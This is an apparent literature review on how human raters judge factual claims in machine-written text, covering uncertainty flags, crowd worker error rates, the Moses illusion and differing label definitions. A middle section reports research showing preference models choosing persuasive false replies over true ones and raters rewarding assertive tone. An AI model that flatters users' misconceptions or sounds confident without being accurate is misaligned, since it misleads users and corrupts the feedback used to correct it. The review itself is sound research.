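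The effect was inconsistent. On three of the eight questions, the least informed participants did not move in the direction that guessing would predict. Across all participants and questions, removing the "don't know" option shifted opinion toward an even split by only about one percentage point, a statistically insignificant change. Omitting the option thus produces guesses on some subjects, mainly among people who know little about them, and does little harm on others.

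Opinion surveys are an imperfect guide to factuality ratings because, unlike a claim about a power plant, an opinion on the estate tax has no correct answer that someone can look up. Research on factual questions is more relevant. Elkjær and Wlezien cite a 2011 study by Luskin and Bullock, which found that "don't know" answers to such questions mostly reflect a real lack of knowledge.

The effort each choice takes also matters. In an online survey, choosing "don't know" takes one click, like any other answer. In Scarecrow, flagging a claim takes several steps and earns nothing extra, while leaving it unmarked takes no effort. A lazy worker would therefore flag too few claims.

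Raters seem to have used the flags selectively. In a sample of roughly 500 readings of paragraphs by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, Dou and colleagues counted about 483 Needs Google flags. That is around one per reading, though a news paragraph of that length often has several names, dates and figures.

A worker who already suspects an error may still choose the flag, because it needs less explanation than an Encyclopedic error does. Some known errors may therefore have been labeled as flags, which would make the count of known errors too low. The published labels don't show how often this happened.

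How researchers pay for "unsure" answers also affects when workers give them. In *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, Ding and Zhou (2016) studied a setup in which workers choose between two labels or say they are unsure, and the majority decides the final label. They argue that researchers must pay for "unsure" answers, because workers will otherwise guess. But each paid "unsure" uses money that could have bought a label.

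In their mathematical model, the option saves money only if enough workers are good at the task. Without it, the main part of the cost is proportional to 1/(2μ − 1)², where μ is the average worker's chance of being right. If researchers could accept labels only from workers whose chance of being right is at least T, and a share η of workers met that standard, it would be proportional to 1/((2T − 1)²η).

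For example, an average accuracy of 0.6 gives a figure of 25. If a fifth of the workers are at least 90% accurate, relying on them alone lowers the figure to about 8. If only one worker in twenty is that good, it rises to about 31, and the "unsure" option wastes money. These figures show how costs scale, not numbers of workers. The model also assumes that workers' confidence is a reasonable guide to their ability, and it treats every "unsure" answer as a lost label. But a Needs Google flag has some value, because it shows a later checker where to look.

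Researchers can find out whether raters are using the flag to avoid making judgments by measuring the share of claims they judge as well as their accuracy. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a machine learning program can raise its accuracy by answering only when it is most confident, but it then answers less often. Similarly, a rater who judged 10 claims correctly and flagged the other 90 would have perfect accuracy but would have judged only a tenth of the claims. Researchers need both figures to compare raters fairly.

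Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a way to measure whether a program declines the right items, by comparing its error rate on the items it declined with its error rate overall. In a similar test for people, raters would guess whether each flagged claim is true, and researchers would check the guesses. If the guesses were as accurate as the raters' other judgments, the raters were probably flagging claims they could have judged. Scarecrow's workers made no such guesses, so its data can't be used for this test.

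## How do raters judge claims they cannot check?

When a form has no option for doubt, raters tend to accept claims they have not verified. The clearest experiments date from 2023. In one, crowd workers missed most of the factual errors that more careful readers found, especially when the text sounded confident. The language models that wrote those texts are obsolete, so their error rates are out of date, but the findings about human readers are more likely to remain valid.

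### Confident answers get fewer error marks

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. They had five language models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some were in the models' normal style. For the rest, a hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex words. Crowd workers then answered yes or no, with no "unsure" option, to a list of questions about each output, including whether it was factually incorrect. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

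The table gives the share of outputs that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer.

| Style of output | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd rate as a share of the researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

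Workers marked the most errors in outputs with a cautious tone and the fewest in assertive ones, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious outputs partly because these were shorter and made fewer claims. Anyone who chose a tone from the workers' marks alone would have picked the least accurate one. Multiplying the workers' error rates by a fixed number wouldn't fix this, because workers missed a different share of the errors in each tone.

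The researchers' percentages come from small samples. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five styles, each percentage describes at most 60 outputs, and 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to about 6 and 14 faulty outputs. They also acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, they found far more errors than the workers did in four of the five styles, and nearly twice as many in the cautious one.

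This experiment's instructions, which are in the paper's appendix, told workers to "use Wikipedia or Google" to check facts. But workers earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both outputs, answer seven yes-or-no questions about each output and score its quality, so they probably left many claims unchecked.

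Workers' general impressions of an output also seem to have affected their marks. In an earlier round with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an output that a model had written for a different prompt. This made the output less relevant but no less factual, and the instructions asked workers to judge factuality regardless of the request. Workers still marked these outputs down for both relevance and factuality. They may have noticed that an answer was bad in one way and assumed that it was bad in others.

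Other workers rated the overall quality of the outputs from 1 to 5 and gave higher scores to more assertive ones (correlation 0.68). In the earlier round, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals did. A model trained on such scores could therefore learn to write more confidently without becoming more accurate. The researchers saw preliminary signs of this in Meta's Llama 2 (2023), whose outputs were more assertive than other models' outputs of similar quality. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

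### Choosing between a true answer and a persuasive false one

Developers also train models on preferences, which are judgments of which of two answers is better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied how people choose when one answer is convincing but false. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy (sound can travel through a vacuum) to hard (the sun is yellow when viewed from space). For each one, a language model wrote two replies to a user who believed it. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the user and explained the error. Five crowd workers compared each pair, making 1,330 comparisons in total. The researchers told them not to check facts and asked only which reply was better.

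The workers usually preferred the true reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The paper shows this decline in a chart without stating the percentages. It also tested a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answer people will prefer and stands in for them during training. The preference model chose the false reply 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the true reply was only a short contradiction, such as "I don't think that's right", the model chose the false one 95% of the time.

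This test was severe because the researchers had a model write 4,096 deceptive replies to each misconception and used the highest-scoring one, while the true replies went through no such selection. They also ranked difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, assigned to each misconception being true, which is an imperfect guide to what people find hard. They warn that a few of the misconceptions may be correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence that persuasive falsehoods can convince unaided raters than of how often this happens in ordinary rating work.

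Sharma and colleagues also had a preference model pick the best of 4,096 replies to each misconception. A language model again wrote the replies to be deceptive, though a few turned out to be truthful. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the preference model's picks supported the falsehood. Always picking a truthful reply when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So in roughly half of these cases, the preference model chose a false reply over a truthful one. Human raters may not be responsible for all of these errors, since the preference model had learned from AI judgments as well as human ones.

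Collecting more preferences would help if raters made unrelated mistakes, because a majority vote would cancel many of them. It would help much less if the same persuasive argument misled most raters. If raters could flag the claim that decided their choice, developers could check it before using the comparison for training, or leave the comparison out.

### How much do searching and expertise help?

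*CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, estimated how much accuracy raters lose by working from memory. Separate groups at four levels of education judged claims either unaided or with a web search. Unaided accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 73.0%. Accuracy with a search ranged from 68.7% to 85.7%, so even the best group misjudged about one claim in seven. Among groups with the same education judging the same set of claims, searching raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points.

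Knowledge of the subject makes a similar difference. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MEDHALU*, recruited 30 people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one. Three people from each group judged each of 500 answers to health questions. The researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to put an error in about three quarters of the answers in the full collection. Raters could choose only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an answer was incorrect.

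| Source of the questions | Experts' accuracy | Laypeople's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on a health website | 81% | 67% | 75% |
| Questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine | 59% | 51% | 71% |
| Questions about medicines | 73% | 58% | 74% |

The last column assumes that the 500 answers had the same proportion of errors as the full collection. On that assumption, laypeople would have been right more often if they had called every answer incorrect. The paper's other figures imply that laypeople caught about 47% to 59% of the faulty answers, while experts caught about 60% to 78%. Laypeople also rejected many sound answers, including more than a third of those to the library's questions. Without an "unsure" option, they both accepted faulty answers and rejected sound ones, the two mistakes that a flag is meant to reduce.

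Experts scored 0.70 overall and laypeople 0.57 on macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to performance on faulty and sound answers. Raters could look things up, and experts reported using medical websites, so the gap doesn't only reflect what the two groups remembered. Raters had two hours for 50 answers, or 2.4 minutes each.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between the experts and the intended labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83), which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 59% to 81%. If GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to insert an error when told to, an expert who correctly accepted the answer may have been marked wrong.

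Some raters hardly read the text. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers paid almost £800 for crowd workers to mark errors in summaries, with separate labels for "incorrect" and "non-checkable" claims. They screened the workers, ran several pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing a simple attention check. Only 24% passed, and the researchers considered the resulting marks poor despite the separate labels.

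### Separating the claim, the rater and the occasion

A rater may choose the wrong label because the claim is confusing, because they lack some knowledge or because they are tired. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical model that separates these causes. For rater i, item j and occasion t, it is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where:

- Y_ijt is the label the rater gives
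- μ_j is the correct label
- β_j is the effect of the item's difficulty
- ρ_i is the effect of the rater's lasting habits and knowledge
- σ_ijt is the effect of that particular occasion

Labels such as "true" and "false" are not numbers, so in practice the right-hand side describes a tendency to answer correctly, which another formula converts into a probability.

The paper illustrates the model with an invented task in which people label claims True, False or Unverifiable from background knowledge:

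- **Item:** The claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression is false, but its ambiguity leads to the label Unverifiable.
- **Rater:** It is true that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. Someone with medical knowledge says so both times, and someone without it answers False both times.
- **Occasion:** A rater correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the sun than Earth is, then rejects the same claim on a second reading.

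In the coffee example, rating the claim Unverifiable counts as a mistake because the claim has a correct answer. But a rater who works from memory may not know what a recent study found. If the label meant "I would have to look this up", the rater would be using it accurately, and scoring it as an error would discourage honest raters.

Chew and colleagues also present a version of the model in which the correct label can differ between raters. They designed it for subjective judgments, such as whether a remark is offensive, but it would also suit a needs-verification flag. A doctor should mark the vitamin D claim as true, while someone who has never heard of the link should flag it. To use it this way, researchers would have to find out what each rater knew, perhaps with a quiz afterwards.

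The paper's data come from a different task, in which four people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They labeled 500 pairs of sentences. If an error is a departure from the consensus label, the standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for occasions. These figures are in log-odds, a scale on which statisticians can add effects together, and they are easier to understand as probabilities:

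| Situation | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Typical item, rater and occasion | 18% |
| Item one standard deviation harder | 32% |
| Rater one standard deviation more error-prone | 23% |
| Occasion one standard deviation worse | 22% |

In this task, the choice of item mattered most. The result may not hold for factuality ratings. Judging a claim about an obscure official takes far more outside knowledge than comparing two sentences, so raters would probably differ more. Four people are also too few to measure such differences well.

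The result also depends on what counts as an error. The same four people reviewed their labels about two months later. When the researchers counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it rejected it in this review, the standard deviation was 1.19 for raters and 0.05 for items. With this definition, almost all the variation the model could explain came from the raters.

Raters can flag claims they cannot check reliably only if they have some idea of the limits of their knowledge. According to the literature review in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), several studies have found that annotators' ratings of their own confidence are usually reliable, but that unskilled annotators tend to overestimate their ability. Flagging may therefore work worst for raters who know little about a subject and don't realize it.

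### Missing errors that one knows enough to catch

Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Factuality raters may similarly leave a false claim unmarked even when they know enough to reject it.

In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested the illusion in a format that resembles a rating form. Participants answered 40 trivia questions, half of which contained an error like the one about Moses. For every question, they could choose the expected answer, a wrong answer, "can't say" (meant for questions that contained an error), or "don't know". The instructions warned that some questions might be impossible to answer.

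In the first experiment, 98 students gave the expected answer to 49% of the faulty questions, as if nothing were wrong. They correctly chose "can't say" for 39% and chose "don't know" for 9%. The second experiment used 200 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website where Dou and colleagues recruited Scarecrow's raters. These workers fell for the error 52% of the time even when a later test showed that they knew the relevant facts.

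Two further experiments, with 613 students in all, tested whether money would help. Some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each incorrect one, while "don't know" cost nothing. These students fell for 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions on average, compared with 8.9 for students without this incentive. They chose "don't know" more often but didn't give significantly more correct answers, so the money seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at spotting errors.

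The "don't know" option resembles a needs-verification flag, and "can't say" resembles an error label. Both were available for every question, yet people still missed many errors. A flag can help only when a claim makes the rater hesitate, so it doesn't catch false claims that seem fine at first glance.

Raters may do better than these participants because their job is to look for errors rather than answer questions. In the original 1981 study by Erickson and Mattson, which Speckmann and Unkelbach summarize, people missed the error in 52.3% of the faulty questions. They missed only 26.5% when the researchers turned the questions into statements to judge as true or false and put the wrong name first.

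The illusion also depends on how well the wrong name fits. Moses fits because he, like Noah, is a biblical figure, but nobody was fooled when the name was Nixon. The Scarecrow example of Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan is closer to Nixon, because most readers can see the error. The error would be easier to miss if the sentence named a real Japanese politician who had never held the office, even for someone who knew who the prime minister was. Language models often make plausible errors like this.

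Experts are less likely to fall for the Moses illusion, according to Cantor and Marsh's *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (2017), as cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people also catch more errors when errors are common. So if a newer language model makes fewer mistakes, raters may miss a larger share of them, and the drop in known errors would then exaggerate the improvement.

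Haste probably makes such oversights more likely. *Reading and skimming clinical information* tracked medical students' eye movements as they read accurate and inaccurate clinical statements. Students spent longer rereading the inaccurate statements when they read for comprehension, but accuracy made no significant difference to rereading when they skimmed. The study didn't measure whether students marked errors, but it suggests that people in a hurry compare a text less thoroughly with what they already know. Encouraging readers to monitor the material doesn't solve the problem, since readers given such a task in three experiments in *Validation of illustrated texts* still often missed inconsistencies within it.

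Smooth writing may also lead raters to accept false claims. People are more likely to judge a claim as true if it is easy to read, imagine or remember, according to research summarized in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. Repetition has the same effect, even on claims people know to be false, according to earlier studies cited in *That's just like, your opinion, man*. But *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that this effect disappears when people concentrate on accuracy. A rater who considers each claim separately should therefore be less vulnerable than one who reads for a general impression.

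### Would a flag change these judgments?

No known study compares how the same raters judge the same texts with and without the option to flag claims as needing verification. Research shows that raters accept many false claims when they don't have this option, but not how many of those claims they would flag if they did.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of labeling. Ding and Zhou cite experiments by Zhong and colleagues (2015) in which an "unsure" option improved the quality of crowd workers' labels. In those experiments, a program learned from the labels and chose which items the workers would label next.

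In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), 480 people looked at pictures of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The paper argues, citing earlier work, that an "unsure" option identifies difficult items without encouraging people to avoid effort, but it doesn't compare this form with one that lacks the option. The task also differs from judging facts, because the picture contains everything a person needs to identify the digit, and searching for more information wouldn't make a blurred digit clearer.

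Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by giving each rater two similar sets of texts, one with a flag available and one without, and varying which set came first. They would then look up every claim, including those the raters left unmarked, and count the false claims raters accepted and the true claims they rejected. If raters used the flag according to the decision rule in the previous section, both numbers should fall. If raters mostly flagged claims that raters without the flag correctly marked as errors, the flag would be replacing useful judgments.

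Giving raters cautious and assertive versions of the same texts, like those of Hosking and colleagues, could show whether a flag makes them trust a confident tone less. A quiz at the end, like the one Speckmann and Unkelbach gave, would distinguish false claims that raters could not have recognized from those they overlooked.

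## How does the label differ from "not checkable", "not enough information" and "unsupported"?

A needs-verification flag means that the rater does not know whether a claim is true. Other labels for unsettled claims can mean that the evidence would take too long to find, or that the claim goes beyond what a particular document says. Researchers also use some of these labels in more than one sense, so a count of "unverifiable" claims is hard to interpret without the instructions the raters followed.

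| Label | What is missing | What could settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Needs verification | The rater's own knowledge | A look-up, or a rater who knows the subject |
| Not checkable | Evidence the rater can get in the time allowed | More time, or records that are not public |
| Not enough information | Evidence in the collection that a fact-checker searched | A search of other sources |
| Unsupported | Backing in a given source | Another reliable source |
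| Opinion | A fact to check | Nothing |

If a scheme also counts contradicted claims as unsupported, the source may already settle them.

A flagged claim may take seconds to confirm or may turn out to be "not checkable", and a rater who hasn't searched usually can't tell which.

Opinions don't need a second-round check because no search could settle them. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) told raters to leave phrases such as "a lightweight smartphone" unmarked, because such judgments depend on context. The boundary between opinion and fact isn't always clear. Thomson and Reiter count "strong" as a wrong word in a basketball story's claim that the Memphis Grizzlies had a "strong" first half, since the Grizzlies were behind 46–52 at the time. A statement about what a player was worried about is also a factual claim, even if nobody else can check it.

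### One claim, four labels

The same example story, about a game between the Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns in November 2014, reports that the Suns' Isaiah Thomas "is averaging 19 points on the season so far". The right label for this claim depends on what the rater can consult:

- A rater working from memory would probably have to look it up, so the claim needs verification.
- A rater who can search but has little time may find it not checkable. This is the label Thomson and Reiter give it, because the usual sources report points per game and per season, not an average up to a certain date.
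- A fact-checker who can search only Wikipedia would probably choose "not enough information", because an article about a player seldom gives his average on a particular day in November.
- A rater who compares the story with the statistics for this one game should call the claim unsupported, because they don't include his earlier games.

All four raters would be applying their instructions correctly. A fifth rater who added up Thomas's points from every game so far could say whether the claim was true.

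Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe a later round of rating in which workers could look at no more than four previous games, and they give this sentence as one that the limit made impossible to check. But the story puts the Suns' record at three wins and two losses, so the team had played only four games before this one, and a worker could have calculated the average within the limit. Near the end of the season, checking the same sentence would have required looking at about 80 games.

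### Three raters who look facts up

Thomson and Reiter wanted a method accurate enough to serve as a standard for testing cheaper ones. It had four steps:

1. **Screening.** Of the 18 workers who tried the qualifying test described earlier, ten made no effort, four failed and four passed, three of whom took the job. The researchers had already limited recruitment to highly rated workers with a US bachelor's degree, because earlier recruits had submitted poor or empty work.
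2. **Marking.** Each of the three workers read all 21 stories, seven from each of three computer systems. They highlighted errors and labeled them as an incorrect number, an incorrect name, an incorrect word, a context error, not checkable or other. A context error is a phrase that misleads because of what surrounds it, such as wording that implies a player was on the other team.
3. **Choosing the smallest correction.** If a story credited one player with another's points and rebounds, workers marked the wrong name instead of the two wrong numbers.
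4. **Merging.** The researchers combined the three sets of marks, generally following the majority. They ignored small differences in the highlighted words and overruled workers who had clearly broken the guidelines.

The researchers also tried five workers per story, but this had little effect on the results and cost considerably more.

The workers judged whether each statement was true in the real world, not whether it appeared in the system's input data. For example, a system with no data about upcoming games might write that the Suns would next play away against the Boston Celtics. If they did, the sentence was correct, even though nothing in the data supported it. Similarly, a system might write that a game took place in Memphis because its data listed the Grizzlies as the home team. A rule that allowed only facts in the data would make that an error, but Thomson and Reiter counted it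 as one only if the teams had played somewhere else.

They argue that this standard is closer to what users want. It is also easier for workers who know the sport, because they don't have to check whether a fact they already know appears in a particular system's data.

The researchers used "not checkable" both for statements that were impossible to check and for those that would take too long, because both were rare. In the 21 stories, 6 of 418 errors (1.4%) were not checkable, compared with 184 incorrect numbers and 105 incorrect names. Workers who can search rarely need the label, because searching settles most of their doubts. The instructions for the later round also ranked "not checkable" last when more than one label would fit, which would keep its count low.

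Workers often disagreed about whether a claim was checkable. All three chose "not checkable" for only one of the six errors given that label. For three of the others, the third worker marked an incorrect number instead, and for two, the third marked nothing. In five more cases, two workers marked an incorrect number and the third chose "not checkable". The label therefore partly reflects how long a worker was willing to keep looking.

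### Why "not checkable" counted as an error

Thomson and Reiter acknowledge that a statement nobody can check may be true. They counted these statements as errors because, in their experience, such statements were usually wrong. Most of them depended on previous games, for which the systems had no data, and an invented scoring average will rarely be correct.

This reason applies to systems that can draw only on a small table of data. A chatbot may have read the correct figure during training or found it in a web search. A journalist may have interviewed the player and know what he was worried about, even if no reader can confirm it. In such cases, the fact that a statement is hard to check is much weaker evidence that it is false.

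Counting the six statements as errors made little difference here, raising the average from 19.6 to 19.9 errors per story. The choice would matter much more for texts in which a fifth of the claims were not checkable. Before using the same rule for another system, researchers could take a sample of its not-checkable claims and spend the extra time needed to find out how many are false.

For the later round, the same three workers marked 90 stories. In the 60 that the researchers released as training material, 37 of 1,214 errors (3%) were not checkable. Four teams then tried to detect the errors in the other 30 stories automatically. Only Laval University's program found any of the not-checkable errors. It caught half of them, but 81% of the statements it labeled "not checkable" were mislabeled.

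Laval also had one person mark errors using the program's suggestions. This person found 84% of all errors but only 24% of the not-checkable ones. Comparing a number with a table is easier than predicting when other people would have given up looking.

### When "not checkable" means "not in the data"

More recently, Kasner and colleagues gave the same label a different meaning in a study of weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from structured data. A claim was "Contradictory" if it conflicted with the data and "Not checkable" if the data could not verify it. A sentence about a team's next opponent would therefore be not checkable if the data did not include the schedule, even if fans knew the sentence was true. Thomson and Reiter's workers would have looked up the schedule and marked the sentence only if it was false.

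In their guidelines, Kasner and colleagues also told raters to use their own knowledge and, if they were considering Google or ChatGPT, to "just skip that specific fact". In Scarecrow, by contrast, raters flag a claim when they want to look it up. Skipping such facts can also conflict with the definition of the label. If a phone description names the factory where the phone was made, and the data don't, the claim is not checkable. But a rater who is tempted to search for the factory may skip the claim, so the unmarked claims can include some that the data don't support.

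The researchers compared the marks of crowd workers with those of six language models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now several generations old. They measured overlap with the F1 score, which is 1 if two sets of marks match perfectly and 0 if they have nothing in common. When both the highlighted words and the labels had to match, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 0.33. When only the words had to match, it scored 0.46, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. For Meta's Llama 3.3, requiring the same label cut the score from 0.38 to 0.18. These figures cover all six labels, which also included "Misleading", "Incoherent", "Repetitive" and "Other". The models often identified a real problem but chose the wrong label, for example by calling a contradiction incoherent.

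The crowd workers' marks were an unreliable standard, even though only 50 of 230 candidates had passed the qualifying test. When the researchers examined 108 of these marks, they judged 49 to be correct, 17 to have the wrong label, 31 to be simply incorrect, and 11 to be partly correct or undecidable. A model that often disagreed with the workers was therefore not necessarily wrong.

The 2026 study *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* reports results separately for each label. Its "Not Checkable" label also depends on the input data, while "Incorrect Fact" means that the data contradict the claim. "Misleading" covers wording that suggests something the data don't support, such as writing that someone "used to be" an actor when nothing indicates that they stopped. Three researchers marked 240 texts, and the language models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5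 Pro also served as judges.

| Agreement between | Measured on | Incorrect Fact | Not Checkable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (alpha) | Individual words | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Three people (alpha) | Errors per text | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Three people (alpha) | Average errors per system | 0.81 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Two language models (correlation) | Errors per text | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
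| Two language models (correlation) | Average errors per system | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The paper concludes that "Not Checkable" is more subjective than "Incorrect Fact", but the three people agreed less on "Not Checkable" only in the system averages. They agreed about equally well on both labels when marking words and counting errors in each text. "Misleading" was the label they could not apply consistently.

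The two language models had more trouble with "Not Checkable". In the 240 texts that people also marked, GPT-5.1 found 80 such spans and Gemini found 25. The gap was widest in the weather forecasts, where GPT-5.1 marked 20 spans as not checkable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as not checkable and 57 as misleading. Part of the difference is due to the researchers using GPT-5.1's labels to choose texts that included each type of error, which favored examples that GPT-5.1 had marked as not checkable.

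The correlation between GPT-5.1's counts of not-checkable claims and the human counts also varied, from 0.40 for descriptions based on Wikidata, a public database, to 0.99 for ice hockey reports. Each correlation covers only four systems, and with four data points even a correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The study's best small model, which had learned from texts written by a much larger one, rarely added information that was missing from the data, but it still often misreported the data. Combining the two labels into a single count of unsupported claims would have hidden this difference. By a language model's count, the small model made only 0.05 not-checkable claims per text, compared with 0.53 for a model of the same size without this training. But it contradicted the data 1.13 times per text, while three larger models averaged between 0.14 and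 0.50.

### "Not enough information" after a search

The label "not enough information" became common through FEVER, a large collection of claims for developing fact-checking programs. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write its 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labeled each claim "Supported", "Refuted" or "NotEnoughInfo" without knowing the original sentence. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their decision. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

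A "NotEnoughInfo" label is more informative than a needs-verification flag in one respect, because it shows that someone searched and where they looked. If an annotator looked for Dr. Fanning and his foundation and found neither, a later checker would know to try somewhere else. A Scarecrow flag on the same claim shows only that one reader would have wanted to search.

However, annotators checked claims only against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018). A claim could therefore receive "NotEnoughInfo" even if a quick web search would have found the answer further down the page or in a newspaper. The dataset also used a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, so the current version may settle some of these claims.

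Annotators could also miss available evidence. The shared task's organizers acknowledge that the recorded evidence was often incomplete, because annotators had to balance thoroughness against speed. When competing programs retrieved sentences that were not in the original collection, the organizers had people assess them and used them to expand the evidence for the test claims. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) reports that 16.82% of claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and that for 12.15% the sentences come from different pages. An annotator who found only one of two necessary sentences could reasonably, but wrongly, choose "NotEnoughInfo".

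Mistaken "NotEnoughInfo" labels are hard to detect. A reader can check a "Supported" label by reading the sentences that come with it, but "NotEnoughInfo" comes with no sentences, so the reader has to repeat the search.

Later researchers sometimes discard the distinction. *TRUE* (2022), which reuses FEVER to evaluate measures of factual consistency, treats supported claims as "consistent" and all others as "inconsistent". It likewise merges the refuted and neutral claims in VitaminC, a collection based on revisions to Wikipedia. This is reasonable for testing whether a program can recognize text that stays within its source. But a claim that gives the wrong birth date then gets the same label as one that gives a date missing from the source, and the merged labels can't be used to tell them apart.

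### "Unsupported" by a reference

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition to detect hallucinations, or content that a language model has made up. Five people compared each of 4,000 machine-written translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions with a reference and answered yes or no to "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" A rater who would need Google to confirm an obscure statement could therefore still answer "yes" if the reference contained it.

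The guidelines were less clear than the question. Raters first read that the goal was to assess "truthfulness", then that they should mark anything the reference did not support. The guidelines also described hallucinations as outputs that are "more specific" than they should be. But one example, "The study of trees" in place of "The worship of trees", changes the meaning rather than making it more specific. In another, the reference "You're a scam artist" became "You're not a good scam artist", which changes an accusation into an insult about someone's skill. A third was a question, "Why is everyone okay?" in place of "Why is everyone laughing?", and a question is neither true nor false. The "no" answers therefore include additions, distortions and outputs that make no claim.

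Raters were split on 29–32% of the items, depending on the part of the collection. Mickus and colleagues reviewed 200 answers from ten raters, including the five fastest, and found a sensible reason for every one. Many disagreements probably came from the wording of the items rather than carelessness. In one case, the answer depended on whether "cigarette" can mean anything rolled up for smoking or only something that contains tobacco. Reading the reference more carefully or searching for more facts wouldn't settle that.

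### How much do definitions vary?

Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations, all published between 2019 and 2024. They found that definitions differ in three ways:

- **Point of comparison:** raters may compare a text with the material the model received, with knowledge about the world, or with other parts of the same text.
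- **Standard of proof:** a claim may count as a hallucination only if the evidence contradicts it, or also if the evidence can't confirm it.
- **Level of detail:** a scheme may have one category for all hallucinations or several types.

Most studies compared texts with the model's input. Only seven used outside knowledge, and 11 didn't make clear what raters should consult. The standard of proof was generally vague. A reader of those studies often can't tell whether a reported hallucination was false or merely absent from the source.

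Five studies gave no definition. One study that gave a definition told raters to give a 0 if there was "no stuff that is not factual" and a 1 for any mistake or gibberish. Another study's definition, for medical texts, included missing information that could lead to errors in a patient's treatment. SHROOM's guidelines, however, told raters not to mark an output as a hallucination just because it left something out.

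Schmidtová and colleagues found guidelines for raters in 46 of the 64 studies, but examples in only six. Examples matter because they can change how raters interpret a label, as with Scarecrow's training material and the trees in SHROOM. Twenty-seven studies reported no figures on how well raters agreed, and only eight reported all ten of the basic details the reviewers looked for, such as who the raters were and what they earned. The reviewers selected the papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most often, so the sample was not random. Papers that mention these subjects only in passing may well report even less.

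The reviewers recommend that researchers state their choice on each of the three points. None of the listed answers to the first point fits a needs-verification flag, because raters compare the text with their own memories. Researchers who use the flag should therefore describe what their raters are likely to know, since nurses and accountants would flag different claims in the same article.

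## What did the flags show about machine-written and human-written news?

In the Scarecrow study, raters gave news by human journalists more Needs Google flags than text by any of the language models. The models date from 2019 and 2020, so their scores are of historical interest, but the study is still the best record of how raters use such a flag.

Dou and colleagues collected about 13,000 readings of roughly 1,300 paragraphs from five sources. In these readings, workers marked more than 41,000 spans. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and more of them generally make a model more capable.

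| Source | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | Web pages |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Web pages |
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | News articles |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 175 billion | A larger collection of web pages |
| Human journalists | – | – |

Grover has the same design and size as GPT-2 XL, so comparing the two shows the effect of training on news. For the main comparison, all four models used the same settings for choosing words.

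### Measuring marks by the words they cover

The study's main measure is span coverage, the average share of a paragraph that raters marked with a given label. It counts words and punctuation marks, together called tokens:

span coverage = average over all readings of (tokens marked with the label ÷ tokens in the paragraph)

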